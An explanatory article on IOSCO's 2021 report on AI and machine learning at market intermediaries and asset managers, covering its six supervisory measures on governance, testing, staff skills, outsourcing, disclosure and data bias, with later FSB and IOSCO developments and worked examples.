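# IOSCO's 2021 report on AI and machine learning in capital markets and its six measures

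## How the report came about and what it covers

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the international body of the authorities that regulate markets in securities, such as shares and bonds. On 7 September 2021 it published *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (final report FR06/2021), which contains guidance on how those authorities should supervise firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The guidance covers market intermediaries, such as brokers, dealers and investment advisers, which stand between investors and markets, and asset managers, which invest money on behalf of clients or funds.

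IOSCO calls each piece of guidance a measure and addresses it to regulators. The six measures set out what regulators should require of firms, or in some cases consider requiring:

1. Senior managers answer for the firm's AI, and a suitably senior and knowledgeable person approves its first deployment and substantial updates.
2. The firm tests its algorithms away from live markets before deployment and monitors them continuously.
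3. The firm has staff with the skills to build, run and oversee its AI, and its compliance and risk staff can challenge the algorithms.
4. The firm understands how far it relies on outside suppliers of AI, oversees them and has a clear contract with them.
5. The firm tells clients about AI that affects their outcomes, and gives regulators what they need for oversight.
6. The firm has controls to ensure that the data behind its AI are good enough to minimise bias and broad enough for the purpose.

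### IOSCO and its members

IOSCO began in 1974 as an association of regulators in the Americas and became a worldwide body in 1983, according to Egli Costi (2015), in *Institutional Evolution and Characteristics of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO)*. Its members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets in some 130 jurisdictions, according to the press release that accompanied the report (IOSCO, 2021) and figures repeated in February 2026 (IOSCO, 2026). In 2021 IOSCO's Board, which governs the organisation and sets its standards, consisted of 34 regulators, including those of China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom and the two main American ones, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Most members came from smaller or younger markets, and more than 70% belonged to IOSCO's committee for growth and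 emerging markets.

IOSCO has three classes of member. Ordinary members are national securities commissions or similar governmental bodies "with significant authority over securities or derivatives markets", in the words of a by-law that IOSCO (2013) adopted. Associate members have mainly been additional statutory regulators from countries that already have an ordinary member. Affiliates include self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that police their own members. Only ordinary members vote, so public authorities control the organisation.

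IOSCO has no power to make law. As Egli Costi explains, it is a non-profit organisation under a private act of the Quebec legislature, not a treaty, and has had its seat in Madrid since 2001. It could bind states only if they expressly gave it that power and agreed to be bound, which they have not done. In June 2015 its members added an article to the by-laws stating that IOSCO's standard setting, including any document it issues, is "not binding" and creates no legal rights or obligations (IOSCO 2015). A broker or fund manager therefore has to follow a measure in the 2021 report only if a national regulator chooses to apply it.

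### From the mandate to publication

IOSCO made AI one of its five priority issues for 2019, alongside crypto-assets, market fragmentation, passive investing and the online sale of financial products. IOSCO's *Board Priorities* (2019), dated 25 March, promised a consultation report on the "systems and controls" around AI at intermediaries and asset managers. In April 2019 the Board asked two of its policy committees, Committee 3 (market intermediaries) and Committee 5 (investment management), to examine best practices in the supervision of AI and ML and to propose guidance that members might adopt.

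IOSCO then surveyed market intermediaries and held roundtable discussions with them, and it approached asset managers separately. Its Fintech Network, set up in May 2018 for members to compare their experience of financial technology, studied the ethics of AI in securities markets and reported to members. IOSCO does not state how many firms took part, and it reports its findings in terms of "most", "many" or "some" firms. The findings are useful for describing practices that existed, but they cannot show how common each practice was.

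By January 2020 the proposed guidance was ready. IOSCO's *Board Priorities* (2020) announced a consultation for early that year and a final report by the end of it. After the pandemic began, IOSCO (2020) listed the AI work in a press release of 8 April among the projects it would pause or delay, because they required outreach to firms and supervisors who had more urgent things to do. After a short delay, the consultation opened on 25 June 2020 (Central Bank of Ireland, *IOSCO consults on AI/ML guidance for market intermediaries and asset managers*, 2020), and comments were due by 26 October.

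The consultation document, IOSCO's *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (2020), contained a draft of all six measures and ended with six questions:

1. Do you agree with the proposed definitions of AI and ML?
2. Are there risks or challenges that the draft does not mention?
3. Is the proposed guidance appropriate to the risks?
4. Do you tell clients about your use of AI and ML, and if so, what?
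5. What should determine how much information clients and others receive?
6. How do you apply proportionality to your controls over AI and ML?

Proportionality, in the last question, means that controls should match the risk of a particular use of AI, including its effect on clients and markets.

IOSCO received 22 responses, a modest number for guidance addressed to regulators in some 130 jurisdictions. It summarised them, with its own replies, in a feedback statement that forms Annex 3 of the 2021 report. The answers to the second question had a visible but limited effect. Respondents named outsourcing practices, the quality of datasets, and diversity and inclusion as matters the draft had missed. The draft already had headings for outsourcing, data quality and ethics. IOSCO kept them and added a few sentences on outsourcing and on data quality, but under ethics it only inserted a phrase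 that mentions diversity and inclusion. (The feedback statement places the additions in Chapter 3; they are in Chapter 4.)

The final report appeared about eight months after the original target. Its press release refers to a consultation "published in June", which can mislead readers because it means June 2020, more than a year before the final report.

### Scope and definitions

The mandate limited the guidance to the development, testing and deployment of AI, and to conduct risks, meaning the harm a firm's behaviour can do to its clients or to market integrity. The measures cover neither stock exchanges nor regulators' own use of AI, which IOSCO had examined in a research report of February 2017. IOSCO mentions financial stability only briefly, observing in a passage on operational resilience that widespread use of AI could create unexpected connections between institutions, but the six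 measures deal with what each firm does internally.

IOSCO changed its definition of AI between the draft and the final report. The 2020 consultation described AI as "a combination of mass data, sufficient computing resources and machine learning", and machine learning as a subset of AI, so each definition depended on the other. The definition of AI also seemed to exclude systems that did not learn, although much of the automation in finance at the time followed fixed rules. Most respondents wanted a clearer definition, and some asked for a shorter and more precise one.

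In the 2021 report, IOSCO instead used a definition from John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956: "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". IOSCO added that AI is the study of methods for making computers mimic human decisions to solve problems. The new definition is no longer circular, and it can include systems that follow fixed rules. It is also very broad. Plenty of ordinary software imitates some human decision, and IOSCO offers no test for what counts as AI, so a regulator that wanted to write the guidance into its rules would have to decide that itself.

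In its 2021 report, IOSCO defines machine learning as the part of AI concerned with programs that learn from experience without being explicitly programmed. It divides machine learning into three kinds and notes that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain, can belong to any of them.

IOSCO's report correctly describes supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, the algorithm learns rules from labelled data and uses them to predict the labels of new cases. A bank might train such a system on past payments marked as honest or fraudulent. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels and the algorithm looks for structure, for instance by grouping clients who behave alike.

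The report describes reinforcement learning incorrectly. IOSCO writes that the algorithm receives unlabelled data and has to identify clusters of observations with similar characteristics, which repeats the definition of unsupervised learning almost word for word. Only the next sentence, about an algorithm that chooses an action and receives feedback, is relevant to the real meaning. In reinforcement learning, a program observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward or penalty that depends on the result. Over many rounds, it adjusts its choices to gain as much reward as it can in the long run.

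The mistake was also in the 2020 consultation and remained after the definitions were revised. It has little effect on the measures, because none of them depends on the kind of learning involved. It could still confuse a supervisor who used the definition in a meeting with a firm, because one of IOSCO's own examples fits only the correct meaning. In that example, some market makers (dealers that stand ready to buy and sell) were adopting reinforcement learning to reduce the risk of the inventory they hold. A reinforcement learning program might choose what prices to quote, with a reward for profitable trades and a penalty for being left with too large a position.

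### What firms were using AI for

IOSCO found that firms mostly used AI to improve existing processes, aiming to cut costs and increase efficiency. Asset managers were at an early stage of adopting AI and used it mainly to support human decisions.

Most robo-advisers (automated services that recommend or manage investments) ran on simple fixed rules, and only some had begun to use machine learning to make predictions. At most firms that used machine learning in advice, the system generated a recommendation or a suggested mix of assets, and a human adviser reviewed it and decided what to put to the client.

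In risk management, intermediaries used machine learning to watch for early signs that a customer might default and to judge when to write off a debt. They also used it to track volatility, gauge liquidity risk (the risk of being unable to trade or pay when necessary) and scan staff emails for suspicious patterns. Some hedge funds and asset managers used it to monitor the behaviour of individual portfolio managers.

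Intermediaries also commonly used machine learning to check clients. Before they take on a client, they generally have to establish who the client is, a process known as "know your customer". Machine learning helped them spot forged photo identification, recognise the same person in different photographs, and compare clients and transactions with sanctions lists. They also used it to detect fraud, money laundering and cyber-attacks.

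Many intermediaries offered clients a tool called an algo-wheel, which chooses among trading algorithms and brokers. It classifies past trades, predicts how each algorithm or broker would perform in the current market, and recommends one for the order. Traders can send simple orders through the wheel and spend their time on difficult ones.

Portfolio managers had used supervised learning for small-scale predictions for several years. With fees under pressure, managers who had traditionally relied on their own analysts were now turning to wider sources of data, such as social media and satellite or location data. They used these to find trading ideas and forecast asset prices, and some used data on comparable products to price new ones.

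Other firms held back from using AI. Many survey respondents told IOSCO that they lacked the people or the expertise to understand the algorithms fully at every level, and some had decided to limit or avoid AI until they could comply with the law. Old computer systems were another obstacle, and cost may have been one for small and medium-sized firms.

The report describes AI in finance as it stood in 2020 and 2021, and some of the material is older, since IOSCO did much of its work with the industry in 2019 and changed the chapter on uses very little after the consultation. The uses it lists do not include generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the report was published. Jean-Paul Servais, the chair of IOSCO's Board, acknowledged the gap in IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024*. He called the 2021 report "foundational guidance"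 whose principles remained relevant, and added that generative AI made "a renewed discussion" necessary. The supervisory toolkit that IOSCO published on 25 May 2026 covers generative AI and agentic AI, systems that pursue tasks with some independence, according to the announcement in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026).

### The risk areas and the two versions of the measures

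From the same work with firms IOSCO drew up a list of six areas in which AI could cause harm:

- governance: who in the firm oversees its AI
- the development and testing of algorithms, and the watch kept on them once they are in use
- poor or biased data
- transparency, and whether anyone can explain a system's results
- reliance on outside suppliers
- ethics

IOSCO designed each of the six measures to address one or more of the six areas, and the two lists do not match one to one. No measure deals only with ethical concerns, and the measure on staff skills addresses a problem that IOSCO discusses mainly under governance.

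The 2021 report gives the measures in both the executive summary and Chapter 6, with different wording. The summary stays close to the 2020 draft, while Chapter 6 has more of the changes IOSCO made after the consultation. For example, the sixth measure in the summary still calls for data good enough to "prevent" biases, where Chapter 6 has "minimise". IOSCO does not state which version prevails. Chapter 6 is the better one to rely on because it is devoted to the guidance and is the only place where each measure is followed by an explanation. The list at the start of this section and the later accounts of each measure follow Chapter 6.

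## Who is responsible: senior managers, skilled staff and outside suppliers

Under Measures 1, 3 and 4, a regulated firm remains responsible for the AI models it uses, whoever built them. Measure 1 covers who is accountable if a model does harm and who signs off on its deployment and later changes. Measure 3 covers whether the firm's staff understand the model well enough to challenge it. Measure 4 extends the firm's responsibility to models and services it buys.

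Accountability for a model, understanding of how it works and authority to deploy it can belong to different people. A chief executive may be accountable for a trading model she could not explain, while the data scientist who built it understands it fully but has no authority to deploy it.

### What IOSCO found at firms

IOSCO found that most firms governed AI under their existing arrangements, including their procedures for review and senior approval. They generally did not regard AI algorithms as fundamentally different from older ones, and few saw a need for new controls. Most said that senior leaders were ultimately responsible for AI, but at some firms each department or business line decided whether to involve those leaders in oversight. Firms disagreed about whether senior managers in control functions, such as risk management, needed technical expertise.

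Existing governance can work for AI if the people who run it can examine the new systems. Many firms had no compliance staff with the programming background to challenge the development of machine learning algorithms. Compliance, risk and audit staff also had few tools for examining these systems, because much of the technology was still experimental. At some firms, risk and compliance staff concentrated on development and testing, and left monitoring of the system in use mainly to the business line, which had the most to gain from keeping it running.

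Some firms also kept poor records, so their compliance staff could not easily see which parts of the business relied on AI at a given time. This may be the most basic problem, because a manager can hardly take responsibility for a system she does not know the firm is using.

### Measure 1: accountability and sign-off

Under Measure 1, regulators should consider requiring firms to make designated senior managers responsible for overseeing the development, testing, deployment and monitoring of AI. The firm should also have a documented governance framework with clear lines of accountability, which includes its legal, compliance and risk functions. IOSCO states that senior managers are accountable for the results of AI models, "including externally sourced models".

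IOSCO lists four further things that regulators should consider requiring of firms:

- understanding how they use AI and what outcomes they intend
- controls for overseeing and challenging the results, including the underlying data and any models from outside
- a documented method, and an audit trail that covers the whole life of the AI and the whole business
- an assessment of whether the AI fits the firm's appetite for risk and the client's tolerance of it, and whether the firm is using it ethically

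The audit trail is meant to remedy the poor records. IOSCO does not say what it should contain, but a useful one would show at least where the firm uses AI, which version was running, who approved it and on what evidence.

IOSCO's explanation of the measure gives only one national example, the "senior management functions" in the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The regime makes senior managers personally accountable for their firm's activities and requires certification for staff responsible for algorithmic trading, in which computers decide on trades or carry them out. An annex on national approaches explains how the regime applies to algorithmic trading. The firm's governing body should explicitly approve the governance framework, and its management should identify which senior manager is responsible. The regulator then knows in advance whom to ask if something goes wrong.

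The British arrangement gets much of its force from law. In a country without such a law, a firm can still designate a senior manager, but she may in practice answer only to her employer. IOSCO also suggested that regulators and firms might have to consider the responsibilities of data analysts, data scientists and data engineers, whose work regulators have not usually scrutinised. It did not turn this suggestion into a measure.

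The firm should designate a suitably senior person or group, with "relevant and current" skills and knowledge, to approve the first deployment and any substantial updates. Senior managers who lack technical knowledge can appoint others, who need not be senior managers themselves, to help them oversee the AI. The senior managers remain ultimately accountable when they delegate this work.

According to the consultation's feedback statement, some respondents thought the senior people who approve deployments and updates didn't need specialist skills, and asked for proportionality in internal governance. Others supported the measure as drafted. IOSCO kept the requirement but made it easier to meet by letting a firm combine the approval role with that of someone who already oversees its technology or data, and letting a firm in a larger group draw on skills elsewhere in the group. IOSCO also made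 the measure stricter in one respect by adding the word "current", which was not in the 2020 draft.

The combined role is a sensible concession to small firms, which may be unable to hire a separate approver, but it can make approval less independent. A head of technology who chose a system may then approve her own choice. IOSCO's account of British practice recommends that sign-off procedures keep validation separate from development, but Measure 1 does not require this. A firm that combines the roles would benefit from having someone else check the evidence before the system is approved.

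### Measure 3: people who can challenge the model

Measure 3 requires firms to have staff with enough skill and experience to develop, test, deploy, monitor and oversee their AI. Compliance and risk staff should be able to understand and challenge the algorithms and carry out due diligence on outside suppliers, including checks on how much the suppliers know. In explaining the measure, IOSCO extends the need for skills to front-line staff and senior managers.

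IOSCO recommends that firms consider mixed teams of business users, data scientists, IT and database staff, and risk and compliance staff. A data scientist might notice that a model was trained only on data from years of rising markets, while a compliance officer might notice that its recommendations are unsuitable for a cautious client. One firm told IOSCO that it had taught all its employees and senior managers about AI, and that this had helped technical and non-technical staff understand each other. This is only one firm's account, but it suggests that the difficulty is partly that the two groups use different terms.

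Under this measure, IOSCO also asks firms for processes and documentation that would allow others to take over a model if a key researcher or data scientist leaves. Otherwise, the firm may find that nobody else knows how to maintain the model.

Much of this reasoning closely follows *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper by Luxembourg's financial regulator, the Commission de Surveillance du Secteur Financier (CSSF). The paper warns that a lack of internal skills may lead to "difficulties in updating the model or over-reliance on external parties", and IOSCO uses the same words in explaining Measure 3. IOSCO's list of people for the mixed team is also nearly identical to the CSSF's, and the CSSF had already identified reliance on a few key people as a risk. IOSCO summarises the paper in its annex on national approaches but does not credit it when explaining the measure.

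The Luxembourg paper is more practical in places. The CSSF recommended that firms have their outside consultants train staff and pass on their knowledge, and that buyers of ready-made packages work out in advance what skills they will need to maintain them. It also wanted firms to involve internal auditors early, or to have outside experts audit the system instead. Measure 3 includes none of this, although the advice on ready-made packages would be especially useful to the smaller firms that tend to buy their AI.

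Most consultation respondents agreed that senior managers needed adequate skills. One objected that it was impractical to expect "the same level of understanding" of AI from them. The respondent proposed that compliance and risk staff should help design and test the overall process, and should understand a tool's purpose and how it should behave. In the 2020 consultation, IOSCO had called it "essential" for firms to have the appropriate skills internally. In its final explanation, IOSCO instead says that regulators should consider requiring these skills, although the measure itself still begins "Regulators should require".

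IOSCO says the final report reflects the respondent's comment, but IOSCO softened the explanation without adopting the proposal. The proposal would have helped, because "understand and challenge the algorithms" can mean anything from reading the code to asking sensible questions about the results. Few compliance officers can read the code of a large neural network, and even specialists often cannot explain a particular output. A firm could train people to meet a standard of knowing what a tool is for and recognising when it behaves wrongly.

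### Measure 4: due diligence and contracts

IOSCO found that some larger firms built AI themselves or with partners, while smaller firms tended to buy it. Many firms also used outside pools of data, and some relied on outside cloud computing. Under Measure 4, regulators should require firms to understand how far they rely on AI suppliers, monitor their performance and oversee them. A firm should investigate a supplier before signing and continue to do so afterwards. It should have a contract and a service level agreement, which sets the required standard of service. These should make clear which functions the firm has outsourced and what the supplier is responsible for.

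The 2020 draft called for clear performance indicators and "sanctions for poor performance". The final measure replaces sanctions with "rights and remedies" and begins the sentence covering both indicators and remedies with "where appropriate". The new term is closer to what a customer can normally obtain, which is a right to have a fault corrected, recover money or end the contract. The feedback statement records no objection to "sanctions", and IOSCO does not explain the change. Most respondents supported clear agreements with performance indicators, but they were concerned that relationships with suppliers were becoming more complex and that regulators might need further guidance.

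The qualification "where appropriate" is also missing from IOSCO's explanation of the measure, which still says that the agreement should contain indicators and provide suitable recourse. The CSSF had written that contracts for ready-made packages "should" contain clear liability provisions, but IOSCO's summary of the CSSF paper changed this to "may".

For more detail, IOSCO refers firms to its outsourcing principles. The AI report of 7 September 2021 describes them as already updated, but IOSCO (2021) announced the new version, *Principles on Outsourcing* (2021), only on 27 October. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *Global standard setter publishes revised outsourcing principles* (2021) that, under one of the basic precepts, the regulated entity keeps full responsibility to the regulator for every task it outsources. Another law firm, Shearman & Sterling, explains in *Revised Global Principles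 on Outsourcing* that the first of the seven principles concerns due diligence in choosing a supplier and monitoring its performance. The precepts also cover two subjects that Measure 4 does not mention, subcontracting and the concentration of outsourced tasks.

IOSCO's outsourcing principles apply to trading venues, market intermediaries, firms that trade on their own account and credit rating agencies. They do not apply to asset managers, on whom IOSCO is only keeping a "watching brief", according to Morgan Lewis. The AI report nevertheless refers asset managers to these principles. Asset managers can follow them voluntarily, and a national regulator could make them mandatory.

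### Dependence on a few suppliers

In 2021 IOSCO warned that expertise in AI might be concentrated in a few firms. It added that the risks of using outside suppliers were not unique to AI and that "proper and efficient outsourcing processes" could mitigate them. That was reasonable for the specialised tools of the time but is less convincing for generative AI, where a firm can carry out due diligence well and still have few suppliers to choose from.

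In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters, divided the supply chain of generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It found that specialised chips were the most concentrated part and that a few global companies also dominated cloud computing. Developing comparable models would take so much money and talent that financial firms often had to choose between using existing models and going without generative AI.

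Some large technology companies operate at several levels of this chain. They may bundle their services, or set prices and conditions that discourage customers from using a competitor's technology. A firm may also have three suppliers that all depend on the same model or cloud company. The FSB calls these indirect suppliers "nth-party" providers, and a failure at one could affect many financial firms at once.

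The FSB's evidence also gives reasons not to overstate the danger. Financial firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in critical functions, and a well-resourced supplier's systems may be more secure and reliable than a firm's own. Open-weight models, whose parameters are available to download, can reduce dependence on suppliers because a firm can run them on its own computers, though closed models were still generally more capable and more widely used.

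Regulators have an incomplete view of this dependence. The FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical the AI was to the business. The consultancy iason, summarising a January 2026 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, says supervisors also face limited access to suppliers' models and growing reliance on technology companies that they do not supervise.

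IOSCO has since given more attention to outside suppliers. Concentration, outsourcing and dependence on third parties were among the risks people raised most often during its research for *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025). Its supervisory toolkit of May 2026 includes an approach to monitoring dependence on AI suppliers, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026).

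China regulates suppliers more directly than Measure 4 does. Under rules that its securities regulator issued in December 2018, companies that supply important information systems to intermediaries must file with the regulator. Measure 4 reaches suppliers only through their customers, so its effect depends on what those customers can negotiate.

### An example: a bought-in model that changes

Suppose an asset manager with 15 staff buys a tool that reads company reports and suggests which shares its portfolio managers should reconsider. The vendor built the tool on a much larger company's general-purpose language model. Six months later, the larger company replaces the model with a new version. The tool looks the same but now gives less weight to warnings about debt.

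The senior manager whom the firm designated under Measure 1 is responsible for the tool before and after the change. At a firm of this size, she may be the chief operating officer and also hold the sign-off role. She first has to decide whether the new model is a substantial update, a term IOSCO does not define. A new underlying model can change any of the tool's suggestions, so it is safer to treat it as substantial and test the tool again. But she can withhold approval only if she learns of the change in advance and the vendor lets her postpone it. If the vendor moves all its customers to the new model overnight, she can only decide whether to keep using the tool.

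The analyst and the compliance officer cannot inspect the model, and the vendor probably cannot either, but the firm's staff can still challenge what the tool does. The firm could keep a set of old reports from companies that later ran into trouble and check whether the tool still picks out the warnings. A portfolio manager could judge whether an omission matters to an investment decision, and the compliance officer could ask whether the firm is still managing the money as it promised its clients. None of this requires programming, but the firm would need to keep records. If the analyst who chose the old reports leaves, her colleagues will need to know why she chose them and what the tool used to find.

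The firm has a contract with the vendor but not with the company that owns the model. The firm could ask the vendor for notice of any change of model, continued access to the old version for a time, and a right to leave without penalty. It could also ask for performance indicators, but the usual ones may not reveal errors in the tool's output, since a tool can be available 99.9% of the time and still overlook a company's debts throughout.

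The vendor can promise only what its own agreement with the model's owner allows, and a firm with 15 staff that buys from the vendor has little power to change either contract. Even a refund of the licence fee would not make up for clients' losses, and the firm would still have to answer to those clients and to its regulator.

IOSCO does not explain what a firm should do when a supplier refuses its terms. To remain responsible in practice, the firm should use the supplier's tool only for work that a person can check, or not use it at all. A vendor that used an open-weight model could offer better terms, since a stored copy stays the same until someone replaces it. The firm could also run such a model itself, but it would then need more of the skilled staff that Measure 3 calls for, and small firms often buy AI because they lack such staff.

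## What must be tested, checked and disclosed

Measure 2 deals with whether an AI system works, Measure 6 with whether the data behind it are good enough, and Measure 5 with what the firm tells other people about it. IOSCO says regulators "should require" testing and monitoring under Measure 2, but should only "consider requiring" controls on data under Measure 6. Under Measure 5, they should consider how much disclosure to require.

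### Measure 2: testing before deployment

Under Measure 2, a firm should test a system in an environment separate from the live one before deployment, so that mistakes do not reach clients or the market. IOSCO says many firms already used this basic method for traditional algorithms.

The tests should show that the system behaves as expected in stressed and unstressed markets and complies with the firm's regulatory obligations. A trading algorithm may work well on ordinary days and then keep selling into a market with no buyers. It may also make a steady profit by placing orders in a pattern that amounts to market manipulation, which a test of profitability alone would not reveal. IOSCO names data privacy and cybersecurity among the other risks to test for, and it wants risk and compliance staff to take part. The firm should test again after any material change to its systems.

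Measure 2 does not mention keeping a record of the tests, although the audit trail under Measure 1 could include one. Canadian rules on algorithmic trading, which IOSCO summarises in an annex, require a written record of tests, including those by the system's supplier.

Stress tests are hard to design. In 2025 IOSCO warned that training data may contain too few examples of financial crises, and none that resemble the next one. A firm can partly make up for this by feeding the system extreme inputs to see where it fails. This technique appears in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report that proposes 12 practices for financial firms.

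The same report describes a large international bank that built a machine learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing model, which did not use AI. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one. Its training data was also unrepresentative of the data it would process in use, so the bank postponed deployment and kept the old model. This is a single case without figures, but it shows the value of comparing a new model with a simpler one, a comparison Measure 2 does not require.

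### From "real-time" to "continuous" monitoring

Firms should also monitor their AI after deployment. IOSCO wrote in its 2020 draft explanation of Measure 2 that they should do so "on a real-time basis". It changed this in the final report to "on a continuous basis", which matches the wording of the measure itself. Most respondents to the consultation supported continuous testing, but some doubted that the benefits of real-time testing would justify the resources.

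The new wording does not specify how often a firm has to check. According to IOSCO's feedback statement, the final report clarifies that firms should consider proportionality when deciding how often to check. But in the explanation of Measure 2, IOSCO only reports that a few respondents did not expect "continuous" to mean "real-time", and does not say whether they were right.

In a 2018 paper that IOSCO summarises, the Monetary Authority of Singapore linked how often a firm should check a model to the importance of the decision and the complexity of the model. A firm should frequently check a complex deep learning model that makes important decisions, while quarterly, annual or rarer checks may be enough for a simple model with little at stake.

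### The kill switch and its European precedent

The draft's stricter wording resembles European rules on algorithmic trading. According to IOSCO's annex entry on the United Kingdom, the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms to apply risk controls before and after trades and monitor their algorithms in real time. Firms must also have a kill switch, a central control that can stop one algorithm or a group of them.

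Real-time monitoring suits trading algorithms because they can send many orders before anyone reads a daily report. It would add little for a model that reviews long-term portfolios once a quarter. Trading firms under MiFID II still have to meet the stricter legal duty despite IOSCO's change of wording.

Under Measure 2, firms should build a kill switch into their controls and give the right people access to it. They should test it before deployment and have a back-up. In the 2020 draft, IOSCO wanted every firm to have a kill switch, but it added "where appropriate" in the final report. The qualification is reasonable for a system that only drafts research notes, since staff can stop using it.

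The back-up matters most where stopping a system can do harm. If a firm halts a trading algorithm halfway through a client's order, someone has to complete or cancel the rest. The Financial Stability Board also describes a gradual kill switch, in which people take over from the system in stages.

### Why a fixed model still needs monitoring

IOSCO justifies continuous monitoring partly by claiming that machine learning algorithms, unlike traditional ones, "continually learn and develop over time". Some do, but developers train many models on past data and fix their parameters before deployment. Such a model then processes new data without changing until someone retrains or replaces it.

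A fixed model can still fail when conditions change. Suppose a firm trained a model to predict defaults during years of low interest rates. When rates rise, borrowers who looked safe may start to miss payments, but the model will keep rating them as before. Specialists call this decline "drift". IOSCO described it in 2025, warning that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically learn from historical data and may not adapt to rapid market changes. The 2021 recommendation to monitor continuously is therefore sound, although IOSCO's reason for it applies only to some models.

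How a firm should test a model depends on whether the model is fixed or updates itself. With a fixed model, the firm can compare predictions with actual outcomes and treat each retraining as a material change that requires new tests. A model that updates itself soon differs from the version the firm tested. For such models, the Financial Stability Board recommends more frequent and intensive monitoring, with new tests and extra checks for bias where necessary.

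French financial regulators suggested in 2018 that firms regularly run their algorithms on a standard set of data, according to IOSCO. This could show whether a model that updates itself has changed. A fixed model would normally give the same results on this data however much the market had changed, so the firm would also need recent data. The French regulators separately recommended tools for detecting drift.

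### Testing generative AI

A successful test is harder to define for generative AI than for a model that predicts share prices. A firm can compare a predicted price with the actual one and decide in advance how large an error it will accept, but a summary of a company's accounts can be written in many acceptable ways. The Financial Stability Board therefore expects firms to rely more on human judgement, and suggests including subject experts among the evaluators.

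A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change the answer, and IOSCO notes that even identical requests may not always produce the same answer. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable, so a firm would need to repeat its requests, vary the wording and count the failures. With AI agents, it also has to check whether the steps they took were acceptable, even if they achieved their goal.

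### Measure 6: data quality and bias

Under Measure 6, firms should check the quality of their data sources and whether the data are relevant and complete enough for the algorithm's purpose. The data should also represent the people the system will serve, so that the system does not exclude some of them.

IOSCO says that bias can arise directly, when a model uses a variable such as gender, or from a combination of variables that are not discriminatory in themselves. A model without access to a client's gender might in effect infer it from her occupation, working hours and career breaks. Removing gender from the data would not solve this problem, so it makes sense that IOSCO wants firms to analyse a system's outputs as well as its data.

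Bias can also enter when a firm cleans its data, because someone has to decide which data are wrong or irrelevant. An analyst who deletes every client record with less than three years of history may make the data more consistent but also remove most of the young clients.

IOSCO changed its position on bias in two ways. In 2020 it wanted data good enough to "prevent" biases, and controls to "identify and remove biases". In the final version, the data should be good enough to "minimise" biases, and firms should remove "unjustifiable biases". The feedback statement does not explain either change, though it records objections about proportionality and about whether the measure suited every use of AI.

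"Minimise" is more realistic, since no firm can show that its data are free of every bias, but it leaves unclear how much a firm must do. IOSCO still used the older word, "prevent", when it reprinted the measures in 2025.

The word "unjustifiable" allows for legitimate differences in treatment. A robo-adviser should usually recommend fewer shares to a client who needs her money next year than to one who is saving for 30 years, so older and younger clients will, on average, receive different recommendations.

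IOSCO does not say who decides which differences are justifiable. National discrimination law settles some cases. In others the firm will decide first, even if it profits from the difference, and the regulator might not examine the matter until someone complains. The Financial Stability Board's term "unacceptable bias" leaves the same question open. A firm could at least make its decisions easier to challenge by recording before deployment which differences it expects and why.

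### An example: clients with short histories

IOSCO gives one example of harm from bias, taken from the French regulators. Models based on past behaviour work less well for younger customers, who have short histories, so firms need to find other variables for them.

Suppose a robo-adviser uses machine learning to predict how much investment risk each client is willing to take, and checks the predictions against interviews by human advisers. The figures below are invented.

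| Clients | Number | Accuracy | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 9,000 | 92% | 8,280 | 720 |
| Younger | 1,000 | 62% | 620 | 380 |
| All | 10,000 | 89% | 8,900 | 1,100 |

If the firm requires overall accuracy of 85%, the model passes. But it is wrong about 38% of the younger clients, who make up a tenth of all clients and account for more than a third of the wrong predictions. The firm will see this only if it calculates accuracy for each age group.

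Even if the training data matched the firm's clients exactly, with one younger client in ten, the model could still fail in this way. It has too little information about each younger client, so adding records of people with equally short histories might not help much. The firm could ask younger clients about their income, savings and plans, or have a human adviser review their results. It would also have to check any new variables for bias.

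The firm's overall accuracy could also fall without any change in the model. If 3,000 more younger clients joined and accuracy for each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would drop to about 83%. Continuous monitoring under Measure 2 should detect this.

With generative AI, a firm may be unable to check the training data at all. IOSCO found in 2025 that there was typically little transparency about a model's training data, and that users might be unable to judge the data's quality or bias. The firm can still test the outputs, for instance by submitting the same client profile many times, changing only the age, and seeing whether the recommendations differ for no good reason.

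### Measure 5: telling clients and regulators

Under Measure 5, regulators should consider requiring firms to give clients "meaningful information" about AI that affects their outcomes. Regulators should also consider what disclosures they need from firms for oversight. IOSCO wants firms to use language that lets clients understand the main features of a service and how the use of AI affects them.

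IOSCO does not list what regulators should receive. In the example, a supervisor would probably want the accuracy for each age group, the test records and the history of changes to the model. Most clients would have little use for the test records.

IOSCO says transparency can build trust and help clients make informed decisions. It also warns that "excessive transparency" could confuse people or help them exploit or manipulate the models. Manipulation is a danger for some systems. A fraudster who knew which payments set off an alert could avoid making them, and competitors who knew a trading strategy's rules could trade against it.

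The danger is much smaller with a robo-adviser, because a client who gives false answers about her finances mainly risks getting an unsuitable portfolio. An explanation should be short and clear to limit the risk of confusion, but that risk is a poor reason to withhold one.

IOSCO recorded "no substantive feedback" when its consultation asked what firms disclose, though a few respondents said that they adapted their disclosures to the investment strategy and to the client's type and sophistication. One respondent wanted firms to assess the risk and choose the level of disclosure themselves. In IOSCO's earlier discussions with firms, most had supported general disclosure, while some opposed revealing their specific methods.

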